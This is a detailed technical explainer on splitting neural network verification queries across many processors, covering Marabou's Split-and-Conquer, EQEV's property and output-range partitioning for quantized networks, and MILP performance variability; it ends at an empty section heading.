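Split-and-Conquer takes its name and basic idea from cube-and-conquer, a method for very hard problems in Boolean satisfiability, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A cube assigns values to a few of the variables, for instance "p is true and q is false". First, a lookahead solver branches on variables, choosing each one by testing how much the candidates would simplify the formula. It stops according to a cutoff rule, and each unfinished branch becomes a cube. Then a conflict-driven solver, which learns new constraints from every dead end, solves the formula once for each cube.

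*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) states that there can be millions of cubes. Workers can solve them independently, so the method is easy to run in parallel, but it can help even on one CPU. *Concurrent Cube-and-Conquer* (2014) explains that conflict-driven solvers often solve the cubes so quickly that the two solvers together are faster than either alone.

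Wu and colleagues changed both phases. Their algorithm runs the solver on a sub-problem and splits it again if the solver times out, instead of using a cutoff rule to predict when the sub-problem is easy enough. They also replace lookahead, which would require many trial runs on a neural network, with an estimate that takes little compute and is based on each neuron's bounds.

### Why splitting preserves the answer

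An UNSAT answer is correct only if the sub-problems together cover every case of the original problem. Wu and colleagues call a split with this property exhaustive. Later splits preserve this coverage because each replaces a sub-problem with pieces that cover all of it. Split-and-Conquer is therefore sound and complete if the solver is sound and complete and every split is exhaustive.

Sub-problems may overlap, but they must not leave a gap. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) uses Split-and-Conquer for networks with one-bit values. In its example, the algorithm splits an input's range of 0 to 4 into 0 to 2 and 2 to 4. Both new ranges include 2, which is harmless and avoids a strict inequality.

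The algorithm must also stop eventually, which is why F is larger than 1. If the solver needs at most B seconds for any sub-problem, the growing time budget exceeds B after a finite number of splits, and no later sub-problem times out.

### How much work the time-outs waste

A run that times out contributes nothing to the proof, because the solver starts over on the new pieces. (EQEV instead leaves timed-out sub-problems running.) Wu and colleagues prove that when the answer is UNSAT, fewer than 1/N of all solver calls time out, or less than a quarter when N = 4.

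The proof only needs a count of the calls. Let t be the number of calls that time out. The initial split leads to N0 calls, and each time-out leads to N more, so the total is N0 + N·t. The fraction that times out is

t / (N0 + N·t),

which would be exactly 1/N without the N0 in the denominator and is therefore smaller. Wu and colleagues state the theorem for N ≤ N0, but counted this way it holds for any N0. It does not hold for SAT, where the algorithm can stop before it has solved the pieces of the timed-out sub-problems. If all eight initial calls time out and the ninth finds a counterexample, eight of the nine calls were wasted.

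The theorem limits the number of wasted calls, but these calls can take up a much larger share of the time. Suppose that N0 = 8, N = 4 and T0 = 20 seconds. Six of the initial sub-problems take one second each. The other two time out and are each split into four pieces, which take one second each. Two of the 16 calls time out, or 12.5%, but they use 40 of the 54 seconds of CPU time, or 74%.

### Splitting the input ranges

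Input partitioning divides the range of one input. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 between −2 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2. The simplest rule halves the widest range, here that of x2, into −2 to 0 and 0 to 2. The solver then recomputes the bounds of every neuron for each half. If the input to a neuron is x1 + 2·x2 + 2, it lies between −4 and 7 on the whole region, so the neuron is unstable. In the upper half, the input lies between 0 and 7, so the neuron is always active. In the lower half, it lies between −4 and 3, so the neuron remains unstable but has tighter bounds.

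Splitting by inputs works well on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, but it fails on images. In a network with 784 input pixels, each neuron in the first layer adds up contributions from all of them. If the contributions are equally large, halving the range of one pixel narrows the neuron's bounds by only 1/1,568, or about 0.06%, and hardly any neuron becomes stable. Halving the range of every pixel once would produce 2^784 sub-problems.

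Such splits leave the workers with many copies of nearly the same problem. If an image network has 200 neurons, T0 is 20 seconds. Suppose a query on this network takes 300 seconds on one CPU. If splitting made no difference, every sub-problem would also take 300 seconds. The budget would first exceed this after seven rounds of splitting, when it reaches 342 seconds. Starting from eight sub-problems, the algorithm would by then have created 131,072. Real splits help at least a little, but this extreme case shows how input partitioning on eight CPUs can do worse than no partitioning on one.

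### Splitting the neuron states

Neuron-state partitioning directly fixes the state of a ReLU, regardless of how many inputs the network has. For a neuron y = max(0, x), one sub-problem covers the inactive state and the other covers the active state. Branch and bound makes the same split inside a solver, but partitioning makes it before the solver runs, so the two sub-problems can be sent to different workers.

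The choice of neuron determines how balanced the halves are. Wu and colleagues estimate the balance from the neuron's bounds a ≤ x ≤ b, where a is negative and b is positive. They define the neuron's polarity as

p = (a + b) / (b − a).

The value of p lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 when the bounds are symmetric around zero. The neuron is active on a fraction b/(b − a) = (1 + p)/2 of the range.

| Bounds on x | Polarity | Active share of the range |
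|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | 0 | 50% |
| −2 to 3 | 0.2 | 60% |
| −1 to 9 | 0.8 | 90% |

The last neuron is a poor choice. Its output lies between 0 and 9 before the split and has the same range in the active case, so that case is about as hard as the original problem. In the inactive case, the output is exactly 0 and x has only a tenth of its former range, which tightens many other bounds. One worker will probably finish quickly while the other does most of the work.

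The algorithm therefore picks the neuron whose polarity is closest to 0. It considers only the first 5% of the unstable neurons, counted from the input side, because more of the network depends on the early layers, so a split there tightens more bounds. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be 15 candidates.

A solver can also use polarity to choose which half to try first. The wider half is more likely to contain a solution, so a solver looking for a counterexample starts with the active state if p is positive and the inactive state if p is negative. Reluplex can use the same rule for its repairs. If x lies between −2 and 1 and the current values are x = −1 and y = 1, it can restore the ReLU by setting y to 0 or x to 1. The polarity is −1/3, so Reluplex sets y to 0, which corresponds to the inactive state.

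The estimate takes almost no time to compute, but it ignores how strongly a neuron affects the output. A balanced split on a neuron with tiny outgoing weights achieves little. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, returned to the trial runs of cube-and-conquer. Their version of Marabou uses a polarity-based score only to select ten candidates, then simulates splits on each, two levels deep, and counts how many other neurons become stable. If a split stabilises m neurons in one branch and n in the other, its score is mn/(m + n + 1). Nine and one give a score of about 0.8, while five and five give 2.3, so the score depends on balance as well as progress. Across Marabou and a GPU-based verifier, they report up to 57% more solved queries. The trials take a lot of computation, so the method uses them near the top of the search, where a bad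 choice matters most.

Fixing every neuron's state in a quantized network still leaves the values of the rounded integers undetermined, so partitioning by neuron state simplifies the problem less than it does in a ReLU network. Huang and colleagues rebuilt this method for quantized networks as a baseline for EQEV.

### Removing lopsided neurons beforehand

Splitting on a neuron divides the work poorly when one half is much easier than the other, but the solver may be able to rule out the easy half quickly. Wu and colleagues use this in a preprocessing step called iterative propagation. For each unstable neuron, the algorithm temporarily assumes the state with the narrower range and runs the solver for up to two seconds. If the solver returns UNSAT, every counterexample must have the neuron in the other state, so the algorithm fixes it there. Each fixed neuron tightens the bounds of others,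 so the algorithm rechecks the remaining neurons until a full pass fixes none.

The solver can fix some neurons that even exact bounds would leave unstable, because it also takes the negated property into account. For example, a neuron with bounds of −1 and 9 may be inactive for some allowed inputs. If none of those inputs violates the property, the search for a counterexample can treat the neuron as active.

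The trials are independent, so they are easy to run in parallel. One pass over 300 neurons takes at most 600 seconds of CPU time, or 75 seconds on eight CPUs. In a separate test on 120 queries, longer trials fixed more neurons, but beyond eight seconds per neuron they no longer saved time overall.

### Results on 680 queries

Wu and colleagues tested these techniques on three groups of networks. The 180 ACAS Xu queries cover four properties of 45 networks. The 200 TinyTaxiNet queries cover two networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image of 128 or 2,048 pixels, and check whether small changes in brightness can shift the estimate by several metres. The 300 MNIST queries check whether small changes to a digit can produce a particular wrong label on narrow networks with 10 or 20 hidden layers. Each query had a one-hour limit. The sequential version of Marabou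 ran on one CPU, and all other configurations ran on eight.

The experiment also included Neurify, then a leading verifier, which uses interval analysis and can run in parallel too. The table gives the number of queries each configuration solved, counting both SAT and UNSAT results.

| Configuration | ACAS Xu (180) | TinyTaxiNet (200) | MNIST (300) | All (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, one CPU | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
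| Input partitioning | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Neuron-state partitioning | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| All techniques | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |
| Neurify | 172 | 181 | 180 | 533 |

Input partitioning did slightly better than neuron-state partitioning on ACAS Xu. On the image networks, it solved fewer queries than the sequential solver, even with eight times as many CPUs. The shortfall was entirely in proofs. On MNIST, input partitioning completed 78 proofs and found 19 counterexamples, compared with 140 and 11 for the sequential solver. A proof requires solving every sub-problem, whereas a counterexample in any one of them settles the query.

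The last Marabou configuration uses input partitioning for ACAS Xu and neuron-state partitioning for images. Partitioning alone solves 559 queries. Adding the rule for which state to try first raises the total to 566, adding iterative propagation instead raises it to 562, and adding both raises it to 574. These gains are small enough that another selection of queries might rank the two techniques differently. Iterative propagation also slows down easy queries, and the configuration with it overtakes the one without it only after about 500 seconds.

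Most of the improvement therefore came from splitting on neuron states. Even so, eight CPUs and all the techniques together solved only 23% more queries than one CPU.

Neurify solved fewer queries than the best Marabou configuration but was usually much faster. It completed 133 proofs on ACAS Xu in 1,438 seconds total, while Marabou needed 53,717 seconds for 131. Neurify quickly divides the input region into many small parts, which suits networks with five inputs. It solved very few queries after the first 1,500 seconds, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the number of parts had grown too large by then. The two tools often succeeded on different queries, so running both would have solved considerably more than either did alone.

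### From 4 to 1,000 workers

Marabou's parallel mode runs on a single machine. To see how far the algorithm could scale, Wu and colleagues wrote a second version for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running many short tasks on demand. Each task runs the solver with a time budget and returns either an answer or a set of new tasks. They ran five of the hardest ACAS Xu queries that Marabou could prove in under two hours on four CPUs, using between 4 and 1,000 workers for each. The initial time budget was 5 seconds, and the number of pieces per split rose from 4 to 16 as the number of workers increased.

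The mean solving time fell at a steady rate up to just over a hundred workers. Extra workers helped less after that, though the queries then took only a few minutes. The growing time budgets are one possible reason. A sub-problem created after five successive time-outs cannot start until about 66 seconds (5 + 7.5 + 11.25 + 16.9 + 25.3) have passed, however many workers are available.

The test was small and the conditions were favourable, with five queries that each had only five inputs. The algorithm split these queries by input range. Wu and colleagues did not show how neuron-state partitioning would scale to this many workers, although image networks need that method.

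### Marabou's parallel mode since 2020

These figures are for the 2020 version of Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) compares a newer version with an early one on 745 queries, using a single CPU core for each. The newer version was at least ten times faster on 263 of them. By default, it runs DeepSoI instead of Reluplex. DeepSoI measures the total amount by which the current values violate the ReLUs and reduces it with partly random steps. The newer version can also translate a query into a MILP and pass it to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

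Marabou still offers Split-and-Conquer with both kinds of partitioning. It splits by input range if the network has at most ten inputs and by neuron state otherwise, in line with the 2020 results. It also has a newer portfolio mode, in which every worker tries to solve the whole query with a different random seed and the first to finish provides the answer. In an undated README, Marabou's developers recommend the portfolio for fewer than about 30 threads and suggest Split-and-Conquer for more. Following that advice would now mean using the portfolio for the main experiment's eight CPUs.

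In sequential mode, Marabou can produce a proof certificate for an UNSAT answer, which a separate program can check, so users need not trust the solver. Marabou cannot yet do this in its parallel Split-and-Conquer mode, which is a drawback for safety-critical uses. The July tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) still lists Split-and-Conquer among the tool's main options but rules out combining it with proofs.

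Marabou used Split-and-Conquer at the 2024 annual competition for neural network verifiers, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Marabou is not among the participants that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, or among the 2026 participants. Ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 ran on machines with a GPU, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

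## How can a problem be split by property and by output range?

EQEV splits its queries at the network's outputs rather than its inputs. Huang and colleagues found that fixing neuron states helped little with quantized networks, so they split in two stages that don't involve the hidden neurons. Property partitioning creates one sub-problem for each way the property could be violated. If some of these are still too hard, interval partitioning divides each of them into smaller sub-problems that each cover a range of one output's values.

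### Twenty ways to break δ-equivalence

Let d_j be the difference between the quantized and original networks on output j. For a network with m outputs, δ-equivalence requires

|d_1| < δ and |d_2| < δ and … and |d_m| < δ.

A counterexample only has to violate one of these conditions, so the negated property joins its parts with "or":

|d_1| ≥ δ or |d_2| ≥ δ or … or |d_m| ≥ δ.

An absolute value can reach δ because the quantized output is either too high or too low, so each part becomes "d_j ≥ δ or −d_j ≥ δ". This gives 2m alternatives in total, or 20 for a digit classifier with ten outputs.

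Each alternative becomes a sub-problem that still contains both networks and the whole input region. Only the last condition changes. In the full problem, the largest of ten absolute differences must be at least 2. In one sub-problem, this might be replaced by a single linear inequality requiring the quantized score for 3 to exceed the original score for 3 by at least 2.

Every counterexample satisfies at least one alternative, so the 20 sub-problems cover the original query. Sub-problems for different outputs may overlap. For example, an image on which the score for 3 rises by 2.1 and the score for 8 falls by 2.3 belongs to two of them. The two sub-problems for the same output never overlap, because d_j cannot be both at least 2 and at most −2. Overlap doesn't affect the answer, but several workers may find the same counterexample.

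The split leads to repeated work. All 20 sub-problems contain the same hidden layers, so 20 workers may each have to rule out the same impossible combinations of neuron states. But bounds can sometimes eliminate an alternative before the solver starts. If d_3 lies between −1.4 and 2.6 and δ = 2, the quantized score for 3 can be too high by 2 but never too low by 2, so only one of the two alternatives remains.

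### Why removing the "or" helps

A MILP solver's first relaxation has only linear constraints, so if it allows two points, it also allows every point between them. Suppose the difference d between two networks' outputs lies between −3 and 3, and δ = 2. The condition "d ≥ 2 or d ≤ −2" allows both −3 and 3, so any linear relaxation of it must also allow 0, which means it allows inputs on which the two networks agree exactly.

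The encoding shows how this happens. Let y stand for |d| and let a binary variable a choose the sign. Besides y ≥ d and y ≥ −d, the program needs two ceilings:

- y ≤ d + 6(1 − a)
- y ≤ −d + 6a

The relaxation can set a = 0.5, which makes the upper bounds on y equal to d + 3 and −d + 3. At d = 0, y can then be as large as 3, which satisfies y ≥ 2, so the requirement that the networks differ has no effect until the solver branches on a. With ten outputs, the program needs ten of these sign variables, plus more binary variables to select the largest difference.

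In a sub-problem with the single condition d ≥ 2, the relaxation includes this condition from the start. It can still allow neuron values that no real input produces, but those values must give a difference of at least 2. If the relaxation allows no values that do, the solver settles the sub-problem without branching.

A solver given the whole query could reach the same 20 cases by branching on the extra variables first. But it chooses variables by its own rules, and if it starts with hidden neurons, the "or" remains in every branch. Huang and colleagues argue that an "or" often slows MILP algorithms down, and this is one way it can. They did not test property partitioning separately, so its share of EQEV's speed-up is unknown.

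### One sub-problem per wrong label

The same step works for robustness. For an image of a 5, a counterexample exists if any of the other nine scores reaches the score for 5, so there are nine alternatives, one per wrong label. The number of alternatives does not double here, because only a wrong score that is too high breaks the property.

Researchers often state the problem for one wrong label from the start. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) writes it as maximising one target label's score minus the true label's score. The solver can stop as soon as it determines whether the maximum is positive or negative. *FormuEvo* (2026) also fixes one wrong label but looks for the smallest total change to the pixels that raises that label's score to at least the true label's score. To find the smallest change that causes any error, one can solve this problem for each of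 the nine wrong labels and take the smallest result.

δ-equivalence could be treated as an optimisation problem too. Maximising d_j and −d_j for every output takes 20 runs, and the largest result is the greatest difference between the two networks anywhere in the region. This one number would answer the query for every δ at once. EQEV instead fixes δ and asks for a yes or no, which is usually easier because the solver can stop before it finds the exact maximum.

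Splitting a property in this way is older than EQEV. Wu and colleagues designed Split-and-Conquer for queries without an "or" and suggested checking the alternatives separately when a query has one. *DNNV* (2021), which describes a framework for running verification tools, gives a general procedure and proves it correct. The procedure accepts any property built from linear inequalities with "and" and "or". It negates the property, rewrites the result as a list of alternatives and creates a new property to check for each. The original property holds exactly when all the new ones hold. DNNV also adds a few layers to the network so that every new property requires the first output to exceed the second. Tools that support only this form can then check it.

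The number of alternatives depends on the property. Rewriting "(A or B) and (C or D)" gives four alternatives (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), and ten such pairs joined by "and" would give 1,024. The negation of δ-equivalence has no such nesting, so the count grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. Some properties can't be split this way. For example, if the property is that the network never labels any image in a region as a 3, a counterexample must give 3 a higher score than all nine other digits. These conditions are joined by "and", so they form a single sub-problem.

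Splitting a problem into more sub-problems helps only when there are processors to run them. Some GPU verifiers instead merge many properties into one query.

### Splitting the range of one output

Suppose that the sub-problem in which the quantized score for 3 is too high by at least 2 has run out of time. Its quantized output is an integer code q, and interval analysis has shown that q lies between 100 and 155. Interval partitioning divides this range into K pieces. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues set K to 14. The range contains 56 codes, so each piece has four:

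| Piece | Codes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 103 |
| 2 | 104 to 107 |
| 3 | 108 to 111 |
| … | … |
| 14 | 152 to 155 |

Each piece adds two linear constraints to the old sub-problem, such as 104 ≤ q and q ≤ 107. The pieces do not overlap, unlike the alternatives in the first stage.

If all 20 alternatives run out of time and each is split into K = 14 pieces, there are 280 pieces, fewer than EQEV's 336 CPUs. There should usually be fewer pieces than that, since EQEV does not split alternatives that it solves within the first time budget. K is also smaller than the 16 CPUs of one machine, so that the pieces of one alternative can run on the same machine and need little communication between machines. For moderately sized input regions, the range often contains fewer codes than a machine has CPUs. Each piece then holds a single code, and any leftover pieces are empty.

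One could also split the range of the original network's real-valued output, but Huang and colleagues give two reasons for splitting the quantized network's output instead. First, a range of integers can only be divided until each piece contains one value, whereas a real range can be divided forever. Second, after property partitioning, the two outputs appear together in only one constraint, d_j ≥ δ or −d_j ≥ δ, so narrowing the quantized output's range immediately limits the original output. This second reason is weaker, because narrowing the original output's range would limit the quantized output just as directly.

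Another advantage of an integer output is that splitting its range excludes some fractional values that the relaxation allows. For example, q can be 103.6 in the relaxation, but the first piece ends at 103 and the second starts at 104, so neither contains that value. Splitting a real range would exclude nothing. Branch and bound makes the same kind of cut when it branches on an integer variable, but interval partitioning makes 13 such cuts on one chosen variable before the solver starts.

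### How an output range constrains earlier layers

Splitting the quantized network's output range also lowers the upper bound on the original network's score. Suppose the output scale is 0.25 and the zero point is 120, so the codes from 100 to 155 represent the numbers from −5 to 8.75. In the sub-problem where the quantized score must be at least 2 higher than the original, the original score can be at most 6.75 before the split. In the piece with codes 128 to 131, which represent the numbers from 2 to 2.75, the original score can be at most 0.75. For this piece, a solver only has to show that no input gives a quantized score between 2 and 2.75 and an original score of at most 0.75.

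The new constraints also restrict the hidden neurons of the quantized network. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two hidden neurons feed the output, that their integer values h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 100, and that the output before rounding is

v = 100 + 0.4·h1 + 0.15·h2.

This gives the full range from 100 to 155. In the piece with codes 100 to 103, v can be at most 103.5, so the two terms can add at most 3.5. This means h1 can be at most 8 and h2 at most 23. Similarly, in the last piece, with codes 152 to 155, h1 must be at least 92 and h2 at least 77. Tighter ranges in this layer can then restrict the layers before it.

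Pieces near the middle are less restrictive. For codes 128 to 131, the two terms must add up to between 27.5 and 31.5. This leaves h1 anywhere from 32 to 78 and doesn't restrict h2, because many combinations add up to a value near the middle.

Real networks have many more neurons in each layer, which weakens the effect on each one. Suppose that 100 hidden neurons each add between 0 and 0.55 to v. In the lowest piece, they can add at most 3.5 in total. Any single neuron can still add its full 0.55, but at most six can do so at the same time. A linear program can use this joint limit, but an analysis that keeps separate bounds for each neuron loses it.

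Huang and colleagues write that small output regions indirectly constrain the inputs and the states of many neurons. This is true of the neurons jointly, but splitting by output may fix the states of few individual neurons, especially when the region is in the middle of the range. Splitting by input or by neuron state has a more direct effect, because ordinary bound analysis works forward from the inputs and carries the new information into every later layer.

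Information from an output has to travel backwards through the network. Most fast methods for computing bounds cannot do this because, as *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) explains, they use constraints on the inputs only. The paper presents INVPROP, which also uses output constraints to tighten the bounds of hidden layers and does not need a linear programming solver. Each layer's bounds then depend on those of all the other layers, so INVPROP has to refine them several times. EQEV relies on its MILP solver for this, since the solver's linear programs include the output constraints. Recomputing the bounds for each piece with a method like INVPROP might make the split more effective, but the method would first have to handle rounding.

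### Do the pieces cover every code?

The split is safe only if every code from the lower bound lb to the upper bound ub belongs to some piece. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the step t is (ub − lb)/K converted to a whole number, and piece i runs from lb + t(i − 1) to lb + t·i − 1, or to ub if ub is lower.

For codes 100 to 155, the step (155 − 100)/14 is about 3.93. Rounding down to 3 would cover only codes 100 to 141 and leave out the last 14. The step must therefore be rounded up to 4, which gives the pieces in the table.

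Rounding up does not always cover the whole range. For codes 100 to 156, (156 − 100)/14 is exactly 4, so rounding changes nothing. The range contains 57 codes, but the 14 pieces again cover only 56, from 100 to 155, and leave out code 156.

The formula counts the gaps between codes instead of the codes, so it fails whenever ub − lb is a multiple of K. With K = 14, it fails for ranges of 15, 29, 43 or 57 codes, for example. It also fails for a range with a single code, where the step is 0 and every piece is empty.

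Dividing the number of codes by K and rounding up solves the problem. The step is then (ub − lb + 1)/K, rounded up, and K steps of this size always cover the whole range. For 57 codes and K = 14, the step is 5. The first eleven pieces contain five codes each, the twelfth contains 155 and 156, and the last two are empty. A more even split would use 13 pieces of four codes and one of five.

A program that followed the printed formula literally could declare a false property true if every counterexample had code 156 and all 14 pieces returned UNSAT. This is unlikely in practice because the omitted code is at the end of a range that interval analysis usually overestimates, so often no real input produces it. EQEV also keeps the unsplit sub-problem running, which could still find the counterexample if it finished before the pieces did. The program itself may calculate the ranges differently from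 the paper. The formula should still be corrected, since soundness should not depend on these circumstances and the correction has no downside.

The split must also apply to the integer code. The paper describes the range as integers, but its formula uses the symbol that elsewhere stands for the output after conversion back into a real number. Splitting the converted range would miss most of the outputs in some cases. For example, with a scale of 0.25 and a zero point of 120, the converted range is −5 to 8.75, and the step is 13.75/14, which rounds up to 1. The first piece would run from −5 to −5, the second from −4 to −4, and so on up to 8. These pieces contain only 14 of the 56 possible outputs, because each piece ends 1 below the start of the next, which skips the multiples of 0.25 in between.

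### Are the pieces equally hard?

Huang and colleagues split by output mainly because they expected the sub-problems to be more balanced than those from neuron-state partitioning. In neuron-state partitioning, each fixed neuron doubles the number of sub-problems, so fixing nine produces 512, more than the 336 CPUs can run at once. Yet nine is only about 2% of the 400 ReLUs involved in comparing two networks with 200 each. In their experiments, the sub-problems were still too hard after nine neurons were fixed, and new ones had to wait for a free CPU.

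The value of splitting by output depends on how much easier each sub-problem becomes and how evenly the difficulty is spread. The number of sub-problems alone doesn't justify it, because fixing eight neurons would give 256, slightly fewer than the 280 from output splitting.

The authors expect sub-problems based on different outputs to be about equally hard, because each output is a function almost as large as the whole network. They argue that the bounds on hidden neurons are too loose and allow some combinations of neuron states that never occur. Sub-problems for these combinations are probably trivial, while others are as hard as the original problem.

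This argument relies on the size of the sub-problems, which is a poor guide to their difficulty, as Tjeng and colleagues found with their MNIST networks. Some outputs of a network can also be harder to check than others. Suppose that δ = 1.9, and that quantization can change the score for 1 by at most 0.8 and the score for 8 by at most 1.85. A rough relaxation may be enough to show that the first change never reaches 1.9. The second comes within 0.05 of δ, so the solver may need to branch many times. When δ is this close to the largest real difference, as in EQEV's main experiments, a few outputs probably account for most of the work.

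Loose bounds produce trivial sub-problems when splitting by output range, as they do when splitting by neuron state. Interval analysis may put the code between 100 and 155 when real inputs only produce codes from 115 to 140. Six of the 14 pieces then contain no reachable code. The solver may quickly reject codes 100 to 103 but take longer to reject 108 to 111, which are closer to values that do occur. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some pieces may be empty, but they expect the rest to be fairly balanced. Loose bounds do less harm with output splitting because each alternative has at most 14 pieces, whereas the number of neuron-state sub-problems doubles with every split.

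Testing the claim about balance would require the solving times of individual sub-problems, but the paper gives only total times. EQEV solved more queries than the version that splits by neuron state, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the split because the other version also stops and restarts sub-problems that time out. The paper gives this as one reason for that version's poor results.

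### Where output splitting should do badly

The number of pieces the method can produce depends on the number of outputs. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 2,000 alternatives, about six for each of the 336 CPUs, before EQEV splits any output range. A network that estimates one number has only two alternatives and at most 28 pieces, so most of the CPUs would be idle.

Wide ranges also make the split less useful. If the input region is so large that the output can take any of the 256 codes, 14 pieces contain up to 19 codes each. Restricting the output to that many codes does little to constrain the hidden layers, and the relaxation still allows many false solutions. A larger K would give narrower pieces, but they would no longer all fit on one machine. Very narrow ranges limit the number of pieces. If only two codes are possible, the query can be split into only two pieces, however hard it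 is.

A single hard piece can also undo the benefit of the split, because the proof isn't complete until every piece is solved. If a piece with four codes runs out of time, it can be split into at most four pieces with one code each. Fixing the code makes the quantized output a constant, but the solver still has to determine which inputs produce it and what the original network computes for them. A piece with one code can't be split further on that output, so any further split would have to use another output, an input range or a neuron state.

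## How do two tiers of parallel work run on a cluster?

EQEV runs work in parallel on two tiers. In the first, processes on many machines solve different sub-problems. In the second, the threads inside each process all work on that process's sub-problem, using different solver settings. The second tier is meant to deal with sub-problems that stay hard, since a proof can't finish before its slowest sub-problem. For the same reason, EQEV keeps working on a sub-problem after splitting it.

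### One query from start to finish

Suppose that EQEV compares two digit classifiers, which gives 20 property sub-problems. The coordinator records the status of each one in a tree, with the query at the root. Huang and colleagues do not state the time budget T0, so the times in this example are invented, with T0 = 300 seconds:

1. At the start, the coordinator sends each of the 20 sub-problems to a different worker.
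2. By 300 seconds, the workers have refuted 12 of them. The coordinator splits each of the other eight into 14 pieces by output range, which adds 112 processes. The eight unsplit versions keep running.
3. At 340 seconds, one of the unsplit versions returns UNSAT. The coordinator stops its 14 pieces.
4. By 550 seconds, the workers have refuted all 14 pieces of six other sub-problems. The coordinator stops the six unsplit versions.
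5. At 580 seconds, the last piece of the last sub-problem returns UNSAT, and so the answer to the whole query is UNSAT.

The run would have ended with SAT if any process had found a counterexample. A sub-problem still unsolved at the experiments' 1,800-second limit would have left the answer unknown.

The paper does not list the rules for stopping redundant work, but they follow from what each result proves:

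| Result | Work that becomes redundant |
|---|---|
| SAT from any process | Everything else |
| UNSAT from an unsplit sub-problem | All of its pieces |
| UNSAT from every piece of a sub-problem | The unsplit version |
| UNSAT from one piece only | Nothing |

The last row includes some wasted work. Once a worker has refuted the piece with codes 100 to 103, the solver working on the unsplit version no longer needs to search those codes. The paper describes no exchange of results between running solvers, so that solver searches them anyway.

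The pieces get the same time budget as the sub-problem they came from, whereas Split-and-Conquer increases the budget at every split. In principle, EQEV can also split a piece that exceeds its budget, but the paper defines only two stages of splitting.

### Why the unsplit version keeps running

Split-and-Conquer stops a sub-problem when its time runs out. Huang and colleagues found that this often discarded a run that was nearly finished, and the workers then spent a long time solving the same sub-problem again in pieces.

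Let P be the time the unsplit version needs, and let p be the time its slowest piece needs. If the coordinator stops the unsplit version at T0, the sub-problem takes T0 + p. If both continue, it takes the smaller of P and T0 + p. With T0 = 300, P = 330 and p = 150, stopping the unsplit version gives an answer after 450 seconds, while letting it continue gives one after 330. With P = 2,000, both policies take 450 seconds. Splitting therefore never delays a proof if the unsplit version continues and every process has its own CPU.

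Keeping the earlier version running takes one extra process for every 14 pieces, or about 7% more CPUs. The overhead would be larger in Split-and-Conquer, which makes only four pieces per split and may split many times. Keeping every earlier version running in a full tree of four-way splits would add about a third to the number of processes.

EQEV could instead split all 20 sub-problems at the start, without waiting. Huang and colleagues wait because the number of sub-problems grows exponentially with the depth of splitting, and because easy sub-problems finish early and free their CPUs. Their reasoning makes sense for a classifier with 100 labels, which has 200 property sub-problems and could have 2,800 pieces. It is less convincing with ten labels, since all 280 pieces would fit on the 336 CPUs immediately. Waiting still avoids 14 needless processes for each sub-problem that finishes within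 the budget.

### What the machines send each other

The sub-problems differ in only a few constraints, so each machine loads the common base program once. After that, the coordinator sends only the changes over MPI. The message for a property sub-problem contains one inequality, and the message for a piece also contains the two ends of the output range. Processes on the same machine communicate through shared memory instead of MPI.

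A rough calculation suggests that sending the complete program each time would add little overhead for the networks Huang and colleagues used, although they write that the overhead would be significant. Their largest fully connected network has 784 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 89,400 weights. Each weight appears once in the constraints for the original network and twice in those for the quantized network, because rounding takes two inequalities, so there are about 268,000 coefficients. At 12 bytes each, the program takes up about 3 MB, and 300 copies take up about 1 GB. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer all the copies in about a second, while a run can last up to 30 minutes. Sending only the changes would matter more for larger networks, or for a method that creates many thousands of short sub-problems.

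### Why a piece can take longer than the whole

The second tier exists because the solving time of a hard MILP is difficult to predict. A sub-problem has more constraints than the problem it came from and should be easier, but Huang and colleagues report that it sometimes takes longer to solve. They attribute this to the many heuristics in modern solvers, which can cause large differences in running time after a small change to the problem.

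Lodi and Tramontani (2013), in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, explain how this happens. At each step, a solver scores its options, such as the variables it could branch on, and picks the best. Several options often tie, and the solver may then take the first in the list. Listing the variables in another order changes that choice, and a different choice early on can lead to a completely different search. Rounding errors can also create or break ties, so the same program can behave differently on two types of computer. In one example, the commercial solver CPLEX solved a sports-scheduling problem on one computer without branching. On another, the same version explored 1,426 branch-and-bound cases and needed 45 times as many steps of its linear programming algorithm.

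Lodi and Tramontani describe a test in which researchers solved each of 67 standard models 100 times, with its rows and columns in a different random order each time. The order makes no mathematical difference, but it can greatly change the running time. The slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest for the most stable model and 915 times as long for the least stable.

Splitting makes this variability more harmful, because one slow piece is enough to delay a proof. Suppose that each piece has a 5% chance of an extremely slow run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 14 pieces is this slow is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. With 280 pieces, it is practically certain. If two independent configurations work on each piece, both are this slow only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of a delay falls to 3% for 14 pieces and 50% for 280. Real configurations are not independent,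 since some pieces are hard for all of them, so the benefit is smaller in practice.

Variability also makes it harder to tell how much the splitting itself achieves. Lodi and Tramontani discuss an experiment with 38 models that researchers had picked because they were difficult for CPLEX. The researchers tried nine ways of adding a constraint that excluded no solutions, and CPLEX became faster with eight of them, by up to 25%. The constraint only changed the order of the variables, but many of the original runs had been slow through bad luck, so almost any change helped. EQEV selects sub-problems in a similar way, because it splits only those that have just timed out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the fresh start, and restarting the unsplit sub-problems with a new random seed would be a useful comparison.

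### Several configurations on one sub-problem

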